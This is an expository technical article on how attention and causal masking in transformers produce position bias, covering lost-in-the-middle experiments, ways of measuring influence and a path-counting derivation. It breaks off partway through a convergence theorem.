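# How attention biases what transformers use from their context as tasks get longer

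## How a transformer reads its context

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence by letting each element draw on the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far, which are called its context. Software picks one of the possible tokens, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model accepts.

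A transformer can use every token in its context at each step, but it does not use them all equally. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* gives the example of a lawyer searching a 30-page affidavit for a phrase, which the model is more likely to find if it is on the first or last pages. Researchers use "position bias" to mean a systematic preference for some positions regardless of their content, and "lost in the middle" to mean the neglect of the middle. Two related terms are "attention sink", a token (usually the first) that receives large weights although its content matters little, and "attention dilution", the shrinking of each token's share of attention as the context grows. All of these effects involve the arithmetic a transformer uses to combine tokens.

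### Scores and weights

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that serves as the token's representation. An attention head, the basic unit of attention, multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query of token $i$ encodes what would be relevant at that position. The key of token $j$ encodes what token $j$ offers for matching, and its value holds the content that token $j$ passes on. The head then computes

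$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{\ell \le i} e^{s_{i\ell}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention score, which is high when the query and key point in similar directions. The middle formula is the softmax, which converts scores into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$. The output $o_i$ is the weighted average of the values. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps scores from growing with vector size. If the entries are independent with variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, and the division reduces it to 1.

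Take the four tokens "Ada lost her keys", and suppose that the query of the last token gives scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, and they add up to 11.475. Dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. They sum to one because the divisor is the sum of the four numerators. None of them is zero, because an exponential is positive for any finite score: a score of −10 would still give "keys" a weight of about 0.000004. (Computer arithmetic can round a very small weight to zero, but the formula never yields one.)

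Because the weights share a divisor, raising one token's score also lowers the weights of all the others. For example, if the score of "keys" rises from −1 to 2 and the other scores stay the same, the weight of "Ada" falls from 0.644 to 0.399, even though "Ada" matches the query as well as before.

The sums above run only over $\ell \le i$ because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model applies the mask by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which is the only way to get a weight of exactly zero. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) explains that during training a model computes many predictions at once over the same sequence, and the mask ensures that only tokens to the left influence each prediction. Without it, the model could copy the answer from the next position. The mask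 also means that more tokens can attend to early tokens than to late ones. In a sequence of $n$ tokens, the first can receive attention from all $n$, while the last can receive it only from itself.

### Heads, layers and the residual connection

A transformer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so one head can match a pronoun to a name while another picks out the preceding word. The original design had eight heads in each of six layers, and GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. After the heads move information between tokens, a feed-forward network processes each position separately.

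A layer does not replace a token's representation. It adds to it:

$$X^{(t)} = X^{(t-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(X^{(t-1)}\big),$$

where $X^{(t)}$ holds the representations of all tokens after layer $t$. The first term on the right is the residual connection, the path that carries a representation past the layer unchanged. (The feed-forward network has a residual connection of its own, and the formula omits normalisation.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the result as a running sum: the original token plus everything that the layers have written to it so far. Information persists in that sum unless a later layer actively removes it.

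Elhage and colleagues also distinguish two functions of an attention head. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head draws from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. So a token with a large attention weight can still contribute little. For example, a token with weight 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06, while a token with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 3 adds a vector of length 0.3, which is five times as long.

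### How order enters

Apart from the mask, the attention formula doesn't depend on token order, so shuffling the earlier tokens wouldn't change their scores. Models therefore add a positional encoding, which makes attention depend on token positions. The original transformer added a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector before the first layer. Most later designs instead change how attention scores are computed.

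The most common choice for standard multi-head attention, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), is rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed. RoPE splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R^i$ is the rotation at position $i$, the score of the rotated query and key works out as

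$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot \big(R^{\,j-i} k_j\big)}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

The two rotations partly cancel, so only the distance between the tokens remains. Different pairs turn at different speeds. In the standard setting, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024, *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*). The fastest therefore completes a circle roughly every six tokens, and the slowest roughly every 63,000.

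ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which Press and colleagues introduced, is blunter. It subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} - m\,(i-j) .$$

The slope $m$ is fixed before training and differs between heads. With eight heads, it ranges from 1/2 down to 1/256. For a token ten places back, the steepest head subtracts 5 from the score, which divides the score's exponential by about 148. The gentlest head subtracts 0.04, which lowers the exponential by about 4%. ALiBi is therefore built to weight recent tokens more heavily, though the effect is very small in some heads.

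### When unequal use is a bias

The natural baseline is uniform use of the context, where a token with $i$ tokens in view gives each a weight of $1/i$, or 0.001 in a context of a thousand tokens. A model that did this everywhere would average the whole context into every prediction, but attention is meant to select the relevant tokens. For example, to choose between "is" and "are" after "the key to the cabinets", a model should draw on "key" and discount "cabinets", which it can do better with more unequal weights.

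A transformer's unequal use of its context is a bias when it depends on position, length or format instead of relevance. Researchers can test for this by keeping the content fixed and changing only its position, the amount of text around it or its format. *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that changing only the format of the context changed both the distribution of last-layer attention and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and that differences in how common the tokens were in training data did not explain this.

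A model has a positional bias if, as a whole, it treats the same evidence (the text that holds the answer) differently depending on where it appears in the context. A positional pattern inside one head is not enough to establish such a bias. Barbero and colleagues found heads in Google's Gemma 7B that attend almost purely by position, for instance always to the previous token, but this may be exactly what the next computation requires.

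### Four quantities

A claim that a model "ignores" part of its context can refer to attention weight in one layer, cumulative influence across layers, accuracy by position, or behaviour over a whole task. Much confusion in this field comes from measuring one of these and drawing conclusions about another.

**Attention weight in one layer** is the easiest measure to obtain, since the model computes it anyway. Researchers usually sum the weights over a region of the context, and the result depends heavily on the choice of layer and head. *FocuSFT* (2026), which covers fine-tuning for long contexts, reports that 13.5% of attention goes to context content after ordinary fine-tuning. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) instead reports the maximum over heads, because a few specialised heads may do most of the retrieval. If one head out of 32 puts 90% of its attention on a document and the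 others put 5% each, the maximum is 90% but the average is under 8%.

Even a well-chosen attention weight does not reliably show what a prediction depends on. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared weights with other measures of a word's importance and often found no correlation. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that the weights predict importance only noisily. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that this debate mostly concerned BiLSTMs, an older type of network with a single attention mechanism. The findings may not apply to transformers, but transformers add another difficulty because they stack many layers of attention.

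**Cumulative influence** is how much an input token affects the final prediction through all layers and paths. Suppose that in layer 2 the fourth token gives the first a weight of 0.1 and the third a weight of 0.5, and that in layer 1 the third had given the first 0.8. The route through the third token carries 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, four times the direct route, and the layer 2 weights alone do not show it. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to add up all such routes. It multiplies the layers together:

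$$P = R^{(T)} R^{(T-1)} \cdots R^{(1)}, \qquad R^{(t)} = \tfrac12 I + \tfrac12 A^{(t)} .$$

$R^{(t)}$ is a table of shares, unrelated to the rotation in RoPE. $A^{(t)}$ contains the attention weights of layer $t$, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. The bottom row of $P$ estimates how much each input token contributes to the last position, from which the model predicts the next token.

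Rollout is an estimate from attention weights, so it needs checking against measures that involve the prediction. One is the gradient, which measures how much the predicted probability changes when a token's vector changes slightly. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) compute such scores in a single backward pass for a chosen word, the whole predicted distribution or the model's confidence. Another measure is blank-out, which means removing or neutralising one token, running the model again and recording how far the prediction moves. Blank-out is closer to the ordinary meaning of "use", but it can miss a fact that the context states twice, because the model can still use the other copy.

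Abnar and Zuidema compared these measures in a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. Raw weights correlated with blank-out scores at 0.69 in the first layer, near zero in the next three, and 0.29 in the last. Rollout reached 0.71 in the last layer. Rollout's advantage was much smaller in a sentiment classifier, where every attention-based measure correlated with gradients at 0.14 or less. Neither model had a causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout favours early tokens in models that do. Rollout's fixed half-and-half mix is another weakness, because layers differ in how much attention adds to the residual path. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the mix for each layer in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They also compared gradient and blank-out profiles by position in ten language models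 and found that the average profiles roughly agree, with an average distance of 0.06 on a scale where 1 means moving all influence from one end of the context to the other.

**Accuracy by position** measures how often the model answers correctly when the same evidence is placed at different points in the context. The experimenter asks the same question each time and plots accuracy against position. A flat line means no position bias in this sense. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a strict version of this test on small models trained for the purpose. They placed identical items at two positions and compared accuracy when the label at one position was correct with accuracy when the label at the other was correct. Because the items were identical, their content could not explain the difference.

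A token can strongly influence a model's output without making it more accurate. In one sentence that Abnar and Zuidema's model got wrong, rollout was high for a plural noun that was not the verb's subject, and that noun's influence was harmful. Conversely, a model may answer correctly from a token with little weight if nothing else competes with it. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between their influence profiles and retrieval failures to future work. A central question of *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) is also whether falling attention causes such failures or merely accompanies them.

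**Behaviour over a whole task** is the furthest removed from the weights. It is measured by whether a model finishes a piece of work, or still follows its instructions after forty steps. These outcomes depend on thousands of predictions, and attention is only one possible source of error. Even a model with no position bias would complete a 50-step task only about 61% of the time if each step independently succeeded with probability 0.99. To attribute a failure on a long task to attention, one would have to show that the relevant text lost influence and that restoring that influence repairs the behaviour.

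### Three ways for a task to get longer

Task length is the number of tokens a task involves, and it can grow through input, output or turns. With more input, such as a long contract, all the text is there before the model starts generating. Much of it may be irrelevant, and some may resemble the evidence closely enough to compete with it for attention. With more output, such as a long chain of reasoning, each new token moves the point of prediction one position further from the prompt. The text in between is the model's own, including any mistakes. Turns accumulate in a conversation or in the work of an agent that calls software tools. Messages, tool results and the model's replies alternate, and later instructions may revise earlier ones.

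Any of the three can also take a model past the lengths it was trained on, which is a separate problem. Press and colleagues trained a model with the original sine-and-cosine encoding on sequences of 512 tokens. Its predictions improved with up to 20 extra tokens, held steady up to 50, and then got worse.

Token counts don't capture these differences. If attention were uniform, a 200-token instruction at the start of a 20,000-token context would receive 1% of the weight at the last position, whether the other 19,800 tokens were a contract, the model's own reasoning or the record of sixty tool calls. But these kinds of text differ in how well they match the query and in whether they repeat, contradict or replace the instruction. A result for long inputs is therefore weak evidence about long outputs or many turns, which need to be tested separately.

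## Which parts of a long input models use most

The standard test of position bias in long inputs comes from *Lost in the Middle*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023). They gave a language model a question and a set of short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. They moved that passage to different places in the set and recorded how often the model answered correctly. Most later experiments copy this design or change one part of it.

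### The U-shaped curve

The questions were 2,655 queries that people had typed into Google. The other passages were competitors, meaning text that matches the question well enough to draw attention from the evidence. A retrieval system chose the passages most relevant to the question that did not contain the answer. With 20 passages, the input averaged about 2,900 tokens for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The table gives accuracy in per cent by the position of the passage with the answer. The last column gives accuracy when the model was given no passages and answered from memory.

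| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo has the clearest U-shaped curve, with both primacy (a preference for the start) and recency (a preference for the end). It scored 88.3% when given only the passage with the answer. Adding 19 competing passages after that one lowered its score by 12.5 points, and moving the answer passage to tenth place lowered it by another 22, to slightly below its score with no passages. Position affects the other three models less. Scores for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct vary by less than five points, and LongChat-13B mainly favours the start.

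Liu and colleagues checked some simple explanations. Search results usually come in order of relevance, so a model might have learned to trust the first ones. Shuffling the competitors and telling the model that the order was random lowered accuracy slightly at the start and raised it slightly elsewhere, but the U remained. It also remained when random passages replaced the competitors, although accuracy rose overall. Model size did change the shape: the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 showed almost pure recency, while the 13- and 70-billion versions favoured both ends. (Theories of the curve start from the causal mask, residual connections and positional encodings.)

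A second test removed meaning by using random identifiers. The model was given a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs and had to return the partner of a given identifier. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length, but a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window fell to 45.6% at its worst position with 300 pairs. It reached 100% when the identifier to look up appeared before the list as well as after it. The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so when that identifier appears only after the list, the model can't use it while processing the pairs. Repeating the question in this way barely changed how accuracy varied with position for Wikipedia passages, so a late question can't fully explain the pattern there.

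### Moving the question instead of the evidence

In these tests the question stays at the end while the evidence moves, but *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) moved the question itself. Its Context Rot Evaluation, named after the fall in a model's performance as its input grows, uses school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Each problem contains everything needed to solve it. The researchers put the problem either at the end of the input or in the middle, and filled the rest with similar problems with worked solutions, similar problems without answers, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news.

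The experiment covered nine models at 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, with 50 problems in each condition. The table shows how many points accuracy changed when the problem moved from the end of the input to the middle.

| Model | Worked solutions, 8K | Worked solutions, 32K | Worked solutions, 64K | Unanswered problems, 64K | Unrelated prose, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −86 | −84 | −94 | −88 | −32 |
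| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −24 | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −12 | −20 | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| Kimi k2.5 | +4 | 0 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −16 | −32 | −54 | not reported |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | +2 | −50 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −2 | −4 | −18 | not reported |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −34 | not reported |

When the problem was surrounded by worked solutions, results varied widely between models. Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems when they were at the end of a 64,000-token input and 8% when they were in the middle. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 hardly changed at any length. Each problem is worth two points, so small differences mean little. After correction for the number of comparisons, only six of the 27 drops with this filler were statistically significant. These were all three drops for Qwen 2.5-7B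 and the 64,000-token drops for both MiMo models and GLM-4.7-FlashX. MiMo-v2-Flash's drops of 12 and 24 points at shorter lengths are only suggestive.

Unanswered problems lowered every model's score. The four newest models (the last four rows) lost between 16 and 56 points across the three lengths. Losses did not grow steadily with input length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 32, 16 and 18 points as the input grew, and MiMo-v2-Flash lost 76, 20 and 94.

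Among the first five models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% for problems at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because the answers are often small whole numbers and a long input contains many of them. But at 8,000 tokens with worked solutions, every one of Qwen 2.5-7B's wrong answers matched the answer to the last filler problem, which coincidence can't explain. The model was apparently repeating the solution nearest to the end.

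Zhang and colleagues also put a second copy of the problem at the end. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models to within four points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. Putting both copies in the middle helped less consistently. Kimi k2.5 rose from 40% to 92%, but Qwen 2.5-7B stayed at 4%. At 64,000 tokens, they tested a copy at the end on four of the older models, with worked solutions as filler. MiMo-v2-Flash and Kimi k2.5 recovered almost fully, while Qwen 2.5-7B and GLM-4.7-FlashX stayed 10 and 12 points short. The models could evidently solve the problems. It is still unclear from these tests why they failed when the problem was in the middle, because the extra copy makes the problem more recent, more frequent and more prominent all at once.

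These results are weaker evidence of a pure position bias than the size of the drops suggests. When an input consists of dozens of unanswered problems, being last is also a cue to which one the user wants solved. A model that answers a different problem may have misjudged the request rather than lost track of the text. The results with unrelated prose as filler support this reading, since three of the five models tested, including MiMo-v2-Flash, stayed within four points at every length. MiMo-v2-Flash's collapse therefore required surrounding text that resembled the task, in addition to length and a central position. Qwen 2.5-7B, however, lost about 30 points with unrelated prose at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, based on two combined samples.

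The effect may also be weaker for other kinds of task. On multiple-choice science questions padded to 8,000 tokens with worked solutions, all nine models scored 6 to 40 points lower in the middle, but only Qwen 2.5-7B's drop was statistically significant after correction.

### How full the context window is

The original U-shaped results came from inputs of only a few thousand tokens, and some later studies with much longer inputs found no U. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) proposed that the fraction of the context window in use matters more than the number of tokens. They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and filled between 6% and 100% of each window. They placed the relevant text, a short story containing a few facts, before, in the middle of, or after irrelevant text.

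They measured the two arms of the curve separately. With $a_F$, $a_M$ and $a_L$ for accuracy when the evidence is first, in the middle and last,

$$\text{primacy} = a_F - a_M, \qquad \text{recency} = a_L - a_M .$$

If primacy and recency are both positive, their sum measures how poorly the model uses the middle of its input. For GPT-3.5-Turbo in the 20-passage test, with the tenth passage as the middle, primacy is 22.0 points and recency is 9.4, for a total of 31.4.

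The U-shaped curve appeared in inputs that filled up to about half the context window. In longer inputs, the advantage of text at the start fell steeply while the advantage of text at the end held steady, so performance rose from the start of the input to the end. On reasoning questions with a full window, Llama-3-70B did best with the evidence last, worse with it in the middle and worst with it first. TheTERM *lost in the middle* does not fit this pattern, because the start is the weakest position. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for long inputs, found a similar pattern. In inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally favored the most recent text, and in long inputs they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start.

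However, the fraction of the window that the input fills can't fully explain the shape of the curve. The 20 passages took up roughly 70% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 4,000-token window but under 20% of the 16,000-token version's, yet Liu and colleagues found nearly identical accuracy curves for the two. Accuracy was 75.8% and 75.7% with the evidence first, and 53.8% and 54.1% with it tenth. If the fraction determined the shape, the first model should have shown much less primacy. The two may have been the same model with different caps on input length, in which case the advertised windows were not the ones that mattered. Another possible explanation is the length of the training sequences, and Veseli and colleagues themselves suggest that the U may reflect training on mostly short ones.

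Their experiment also separates finding a fact from reasoning with it by asking two questions about each story. In one story, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian, which the story states directly. The reasoning question asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which requires both facts. When Qwen-2.5-32B got the retrieval question right, it also got the reasoning question right 82% of the time. When it got the retrieval question wrong, that fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. When retrieval succeeded, reasoning accuracy also depended much less on position, and for some models hardly at all. Most of the position bias in reasoning on these short puzzles therefore seems to come from failing to find the facts.

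### Differences between models and languages

Even models of similar size can differ in which end of the input they use most. *Position of Uncertainty* (Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B in English, Russian, German, Hindi and Vietnamese, with 2,000 questions per language. For each question, one passage contained the answer, and the others came from random questions in the same dataset.

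Llama 3 8B was most accurate with the evidence first in all five languages. Moving the evidence from first to last lowered its accuracy by 2.1 points in English, 4.0 in Russian, and between 7 and 9 in German, Hindi and Vietnamese. Qwen2.5-7B did best with the evidence last in English, German and Hindi, but the gain over placing it first was only 0.4 points in English, 0.5 in German and 2.4 in Hindi. It did best with the evidence in the middle in Russian and first in Vietnamese. Menschikov and colleagues conclude that position bias depends mainly on the model, with smaller differences between languages. The results support this for Llama's bias toward the start. Qwen's bias toward the end appears in some languages, but it is too weak to count as a firm counterpart to Llama's.

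Telling the model which passage held the answer did not solve the problem. In one condition, each passage carried a relevance score of 1 if it contained the answer and 0 if it did not. The prompt explained the scores and asked the model to decline if none was high enough. Across German, Hindi and Vietnamese, Llama's average accuracy was 62% with these correct scores and 69% without any scores.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, found larger language effects in some recent models. They tested models on multiple-choice questions, keeping the correct option in the same position (first, second, third or fourth) across all questions in a run. When GPT-5.2 was asked to reason step by step, its scores for the best and worst positions differed by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. For DeepSeek-V4, the differences were 1.5 and 2.2. But a list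 of four short options is a very different input from a long document, and the bias had a different shape. Models usually did best when the correct option came first, and their scores did not rise again when it came last.

### Does position matter in real retrieval systems?

In practice, people usually worry about position bias in retrieval-augmented generation, where software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) argues that the bias has only a marginal effect in realistic systems, so developers have little reason to put the best matches at the start and end in case the model neglects the middle.

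They first reproduced the bias under controlled conditions. With one relevant passage and four weak competitors, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B ranged from 79.0% with the relevant passage second to 82.7% with it last. Across models, position changed accuracy by up to five points. They then measured how strongly an irrelevant passage misleads a model:

$$\text{distracting effect} = 1 - P(\text{the model declines to answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{passage}) .$$

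The model should decline to answer when a passage does not contain the answer, so a high value means that the passage leads it to answer anyway. A strong competitor misled the model more at the beginning or end of the prompt than in the middle. When the relevant passage came first, a strong competitor in the middle cut accuracy from 80.8% to 75.1%, and one at the end cut it to 72.9%. Text in the favoured positions therefore has more influence on the model, whether or not it helps.

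Real search systems rank both kinds of text near the top. For over 60% of questions, the ten best matches from modern retrieval methods included at least one strong competitor. Cuconasu and colleagues compared five ways of ordering the top five passages, including two designed around the model's measured preferences. None scored significantly differently from random shuffling. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 74.6% with shuffled passages and between 74.3% and 75.5% with the other orders.

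The experiment gives good reason not to reorder short lists of search results, but it does not show that the models treat positions equally. Moving a passage could correct some answers and make equally many others wrong, so the average would stay the same even though those answers depend on an arbitrary order. The test also covers only short factual questions with five or ten passages. In a long contract or a conversation with an agent, no search system has chosen the text, and the user may not be free to reorder it.

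Competitors can also make position bias larger. Hutter, Rau and colleagues tested prompts of five and ten documents in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*. Three of their four models showed no significant position bias when the evidence was among random documents, but all four showed significant bias when it was among competitors. In one comparison with five documents, moving the evidence from first to last lowered Llama 2's score by 12.45% among competitors and by 1.16% among random documents. The same move among competitors raised the score of Mixtral, another open model, by 6.81%. Developers therefore can't assume that one ordering suits every model, and a test with random documents may miss a bias that appears in use.

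### Recent models and average scores

In October 2026, Li and colleagues repeated the 20-passage test with newer models in English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, using 500 questions per language and the same five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. A 2.1-point gap is about ten answers out of 500, and chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of five positions. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a gap of 6.8 points. In Arabic, the gap was wider for some large models, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4, but was only 1.2 for GPT-5.2. Most of the curves were still faintly U-shaped, with slightly lower accuracy in the middle positions.

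This test surrounded the evidence with random documents, while the 2023 test used close competitors, so the drop from 22 points to about 2 overstates the progress. It is hard to say by how much, because GPT-3.5-Turbo still had a U-shaped curve with random passages.

Li and colleagues also found that "thinking" models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, show almost no position bias. On 65 questions where DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without, the version without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of cases and missed the most relevant document in 28%. But thinking models still show position bias on some kinds of input. When Zhang and colleagues moved a problem into the middle of other, unanswered problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 14 to 22 points even in reasoning mode. Three of the four newest models in their study also used thinking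 by default, and their scores did not drop clearly less than the fourth model's.

Developers' announcements give little evidence of which parts of a long input their models use most. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues searched the main results tables of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 for seven families of long-context tests. One was the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a single fact at different depths in a long text. None of the tables included any of these tests, but together they had 20 of the 28 possible entries for coding and agent benchmarks.

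Some newer long-context tests are harder than finding one fact, but their overall scores don't reveal position bias either. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia), a public comparison of models, includes one called MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution). Its input is a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about tapirs. The model must reproduce, say, the second of those poems and put a given code in front of it. It scores zero if the code is missing, and otherwise its score is the similarity between its text and the correct poem. A poor result can mean that the model neglected part of the conversation, confused similar poems, miscounted them or copied badly.

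*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) uses GraphWalks alongside a second version of MRCR. GraphWalks gives the model a long list of connections between points in a network. The model must perform an operation on the network, such as a breadth-first search, which visits points in order of their distance from a starting point. The relevant connections can be scattered through the list, so accuracy can't be plotted against a single position. GraphWalks tests whether a model can combine information from across its context, but readers can't tell from the score which parts the model missed.

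Averaging over positions can also hide how much a model's results depend on where the evidence is. Over the five positions in the 2023 test, Claude-1.3 averaged 58.0% and LongChat-13B averaged 57.8%, but Claude-1.3 varied by 4.2 points and LongChat-13B by 16.1. LongChat-13B scored nearly nine points higher than Claude-1.3 when the evidence came first, and five points lower when it came last. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that anyone who claims a model uses long inputs robustly should report the difference between its scores at its best and worst positions. Zhang and colleagues add that at least one tested position should lie inside the input, since comparing only the two ends would miss a sharp drop in the middle.

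## Why causal masking favours early tokens

Causal masking favours early tokens when a transformer stacks several attention layers. Within a single layer, the mask doesn't favour any of the tokens it leaves visible, so if a token's attention scores are all equal, it gives the same weight to itself and to every token before it. From the second layer on, a token attends to representations that already contain information from earlier tokens, so an early token influences the last position both directly and through every token in between.

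### Four tokens and two layers

In a four-token context with uniform attention and no residual connections, the first token attends only to itself, with a weight of 1. The second gives a weight of 1/2 to each of the first two tokens, the third gives 1/3 to each of the first three, and the fourth gives 1/4 to each of the four. After one layer, the last position draws equally on all four tokens.

In the second layer the fourth token again gives 1/4 to each position, but most positions now hold mixtures. Position 1 still holds only token 1, position 2 is half token 1, position 3 is a third token 1, and position 4 is a quarter token 1. The share of token 1 at the last position is therefore

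$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)=\tfrac{25}{48}.$$

Token 2 is missing from position 1, so its sum starts at 1/2 and comes to 13/48. Token 3 gets 7/48 and token 4 gets 3/48. Further layers widen the gap:

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.720 | 0.200 | 0.064 | 0.016 |
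| 6 | 0.957 | 0.039 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |

Part of the explanation is the number of paths. A path runs from an input token to the last position and passes through one position per layer, never moving backwards in the text. With two layers, token 1 has four paths to position 4, token 2 has three, token 3 has two and token 4 has one. In general, the number of paths from token $j$ to token $i$ through $T$ layers is

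$$\binom{T-1+i-j}{i-j},$$

which for six layers gives 56, 21, 6 and 1.

Counting paths understates the bias because paths through early positions also carry more weight. Token 1 has four times as many two-layer paths as token 4 but more than eight times its influence. An early token divides its attention among fewer tokens, so each one receives a larger share. The path that stays at position 1 through the first layer contributes 12/48, nearly half of token 1's total. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) describes the disadvantage of late tokens as a short runway, because the last token's content has no later positions to travel through, while the first token's content has all of them.

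### Longer contexts

Uniform attention is a fair description of a network before training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, points out that random query and key matrices give scores that average zero, which makes the weights roughly equal. He derives the influence of every position for any number of layers. For a long context, with $x$ the position as a fraction of its length, the result without residual connections is

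$$\rho_T(x)=\frac{1}{(T-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{T-1}.$$

Influence is spread evenly across the context after one layer, and each added layer shifts more of it towards the start. According to the formula, the first tenth of the context has 10% of the influence after one layer, 33% after two, 60% after three and 97% after six. The last tenth has only 0.5% after two layers. In a long context, each token's share is still small. With 1,000 tokens and two layers, the first token has 0.75% of the influence and the 500th has 0.07%.

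The curve falls all the way from start to end, so its lowest point is at the end, not in the middle. The mask could explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo did best with the evidence first, but not why accuracy rose again when the evidence came last.

A causal mask also has an effect within a single layer, since the number of visible tokens depends on a token's position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how far attention in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models depends on absolute position, beyond what the distance between tokens explains. They found this dependence mostly in tokens attending from the first 25 positions. For the first five positions, removing the mask cut it by 80% in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral. This fits the arithmetic of uniform attention, where going from one visible token to two halves the weight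 on each, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 hardly changes it. An effect confined to so few positions can't account for differences between passages hundreds of tokens into a prompt, but the effect of stacking layers can, because it depends on relative position and stretches with the context.

### The convergence theorem

Attention in a trained model is far from uniform, so the example alone doesn't show that the bias survives training. Wu and colleagues proved a more general result, in which the weights may depend on content and differ from layer to layer. Let $A^{(t)}$ be the attention matrix of layer $t$, counting from zero, and let

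$$P^{(t)} = A^{(t)}A^{(t-1)}\cdots A^{(0)} .$$

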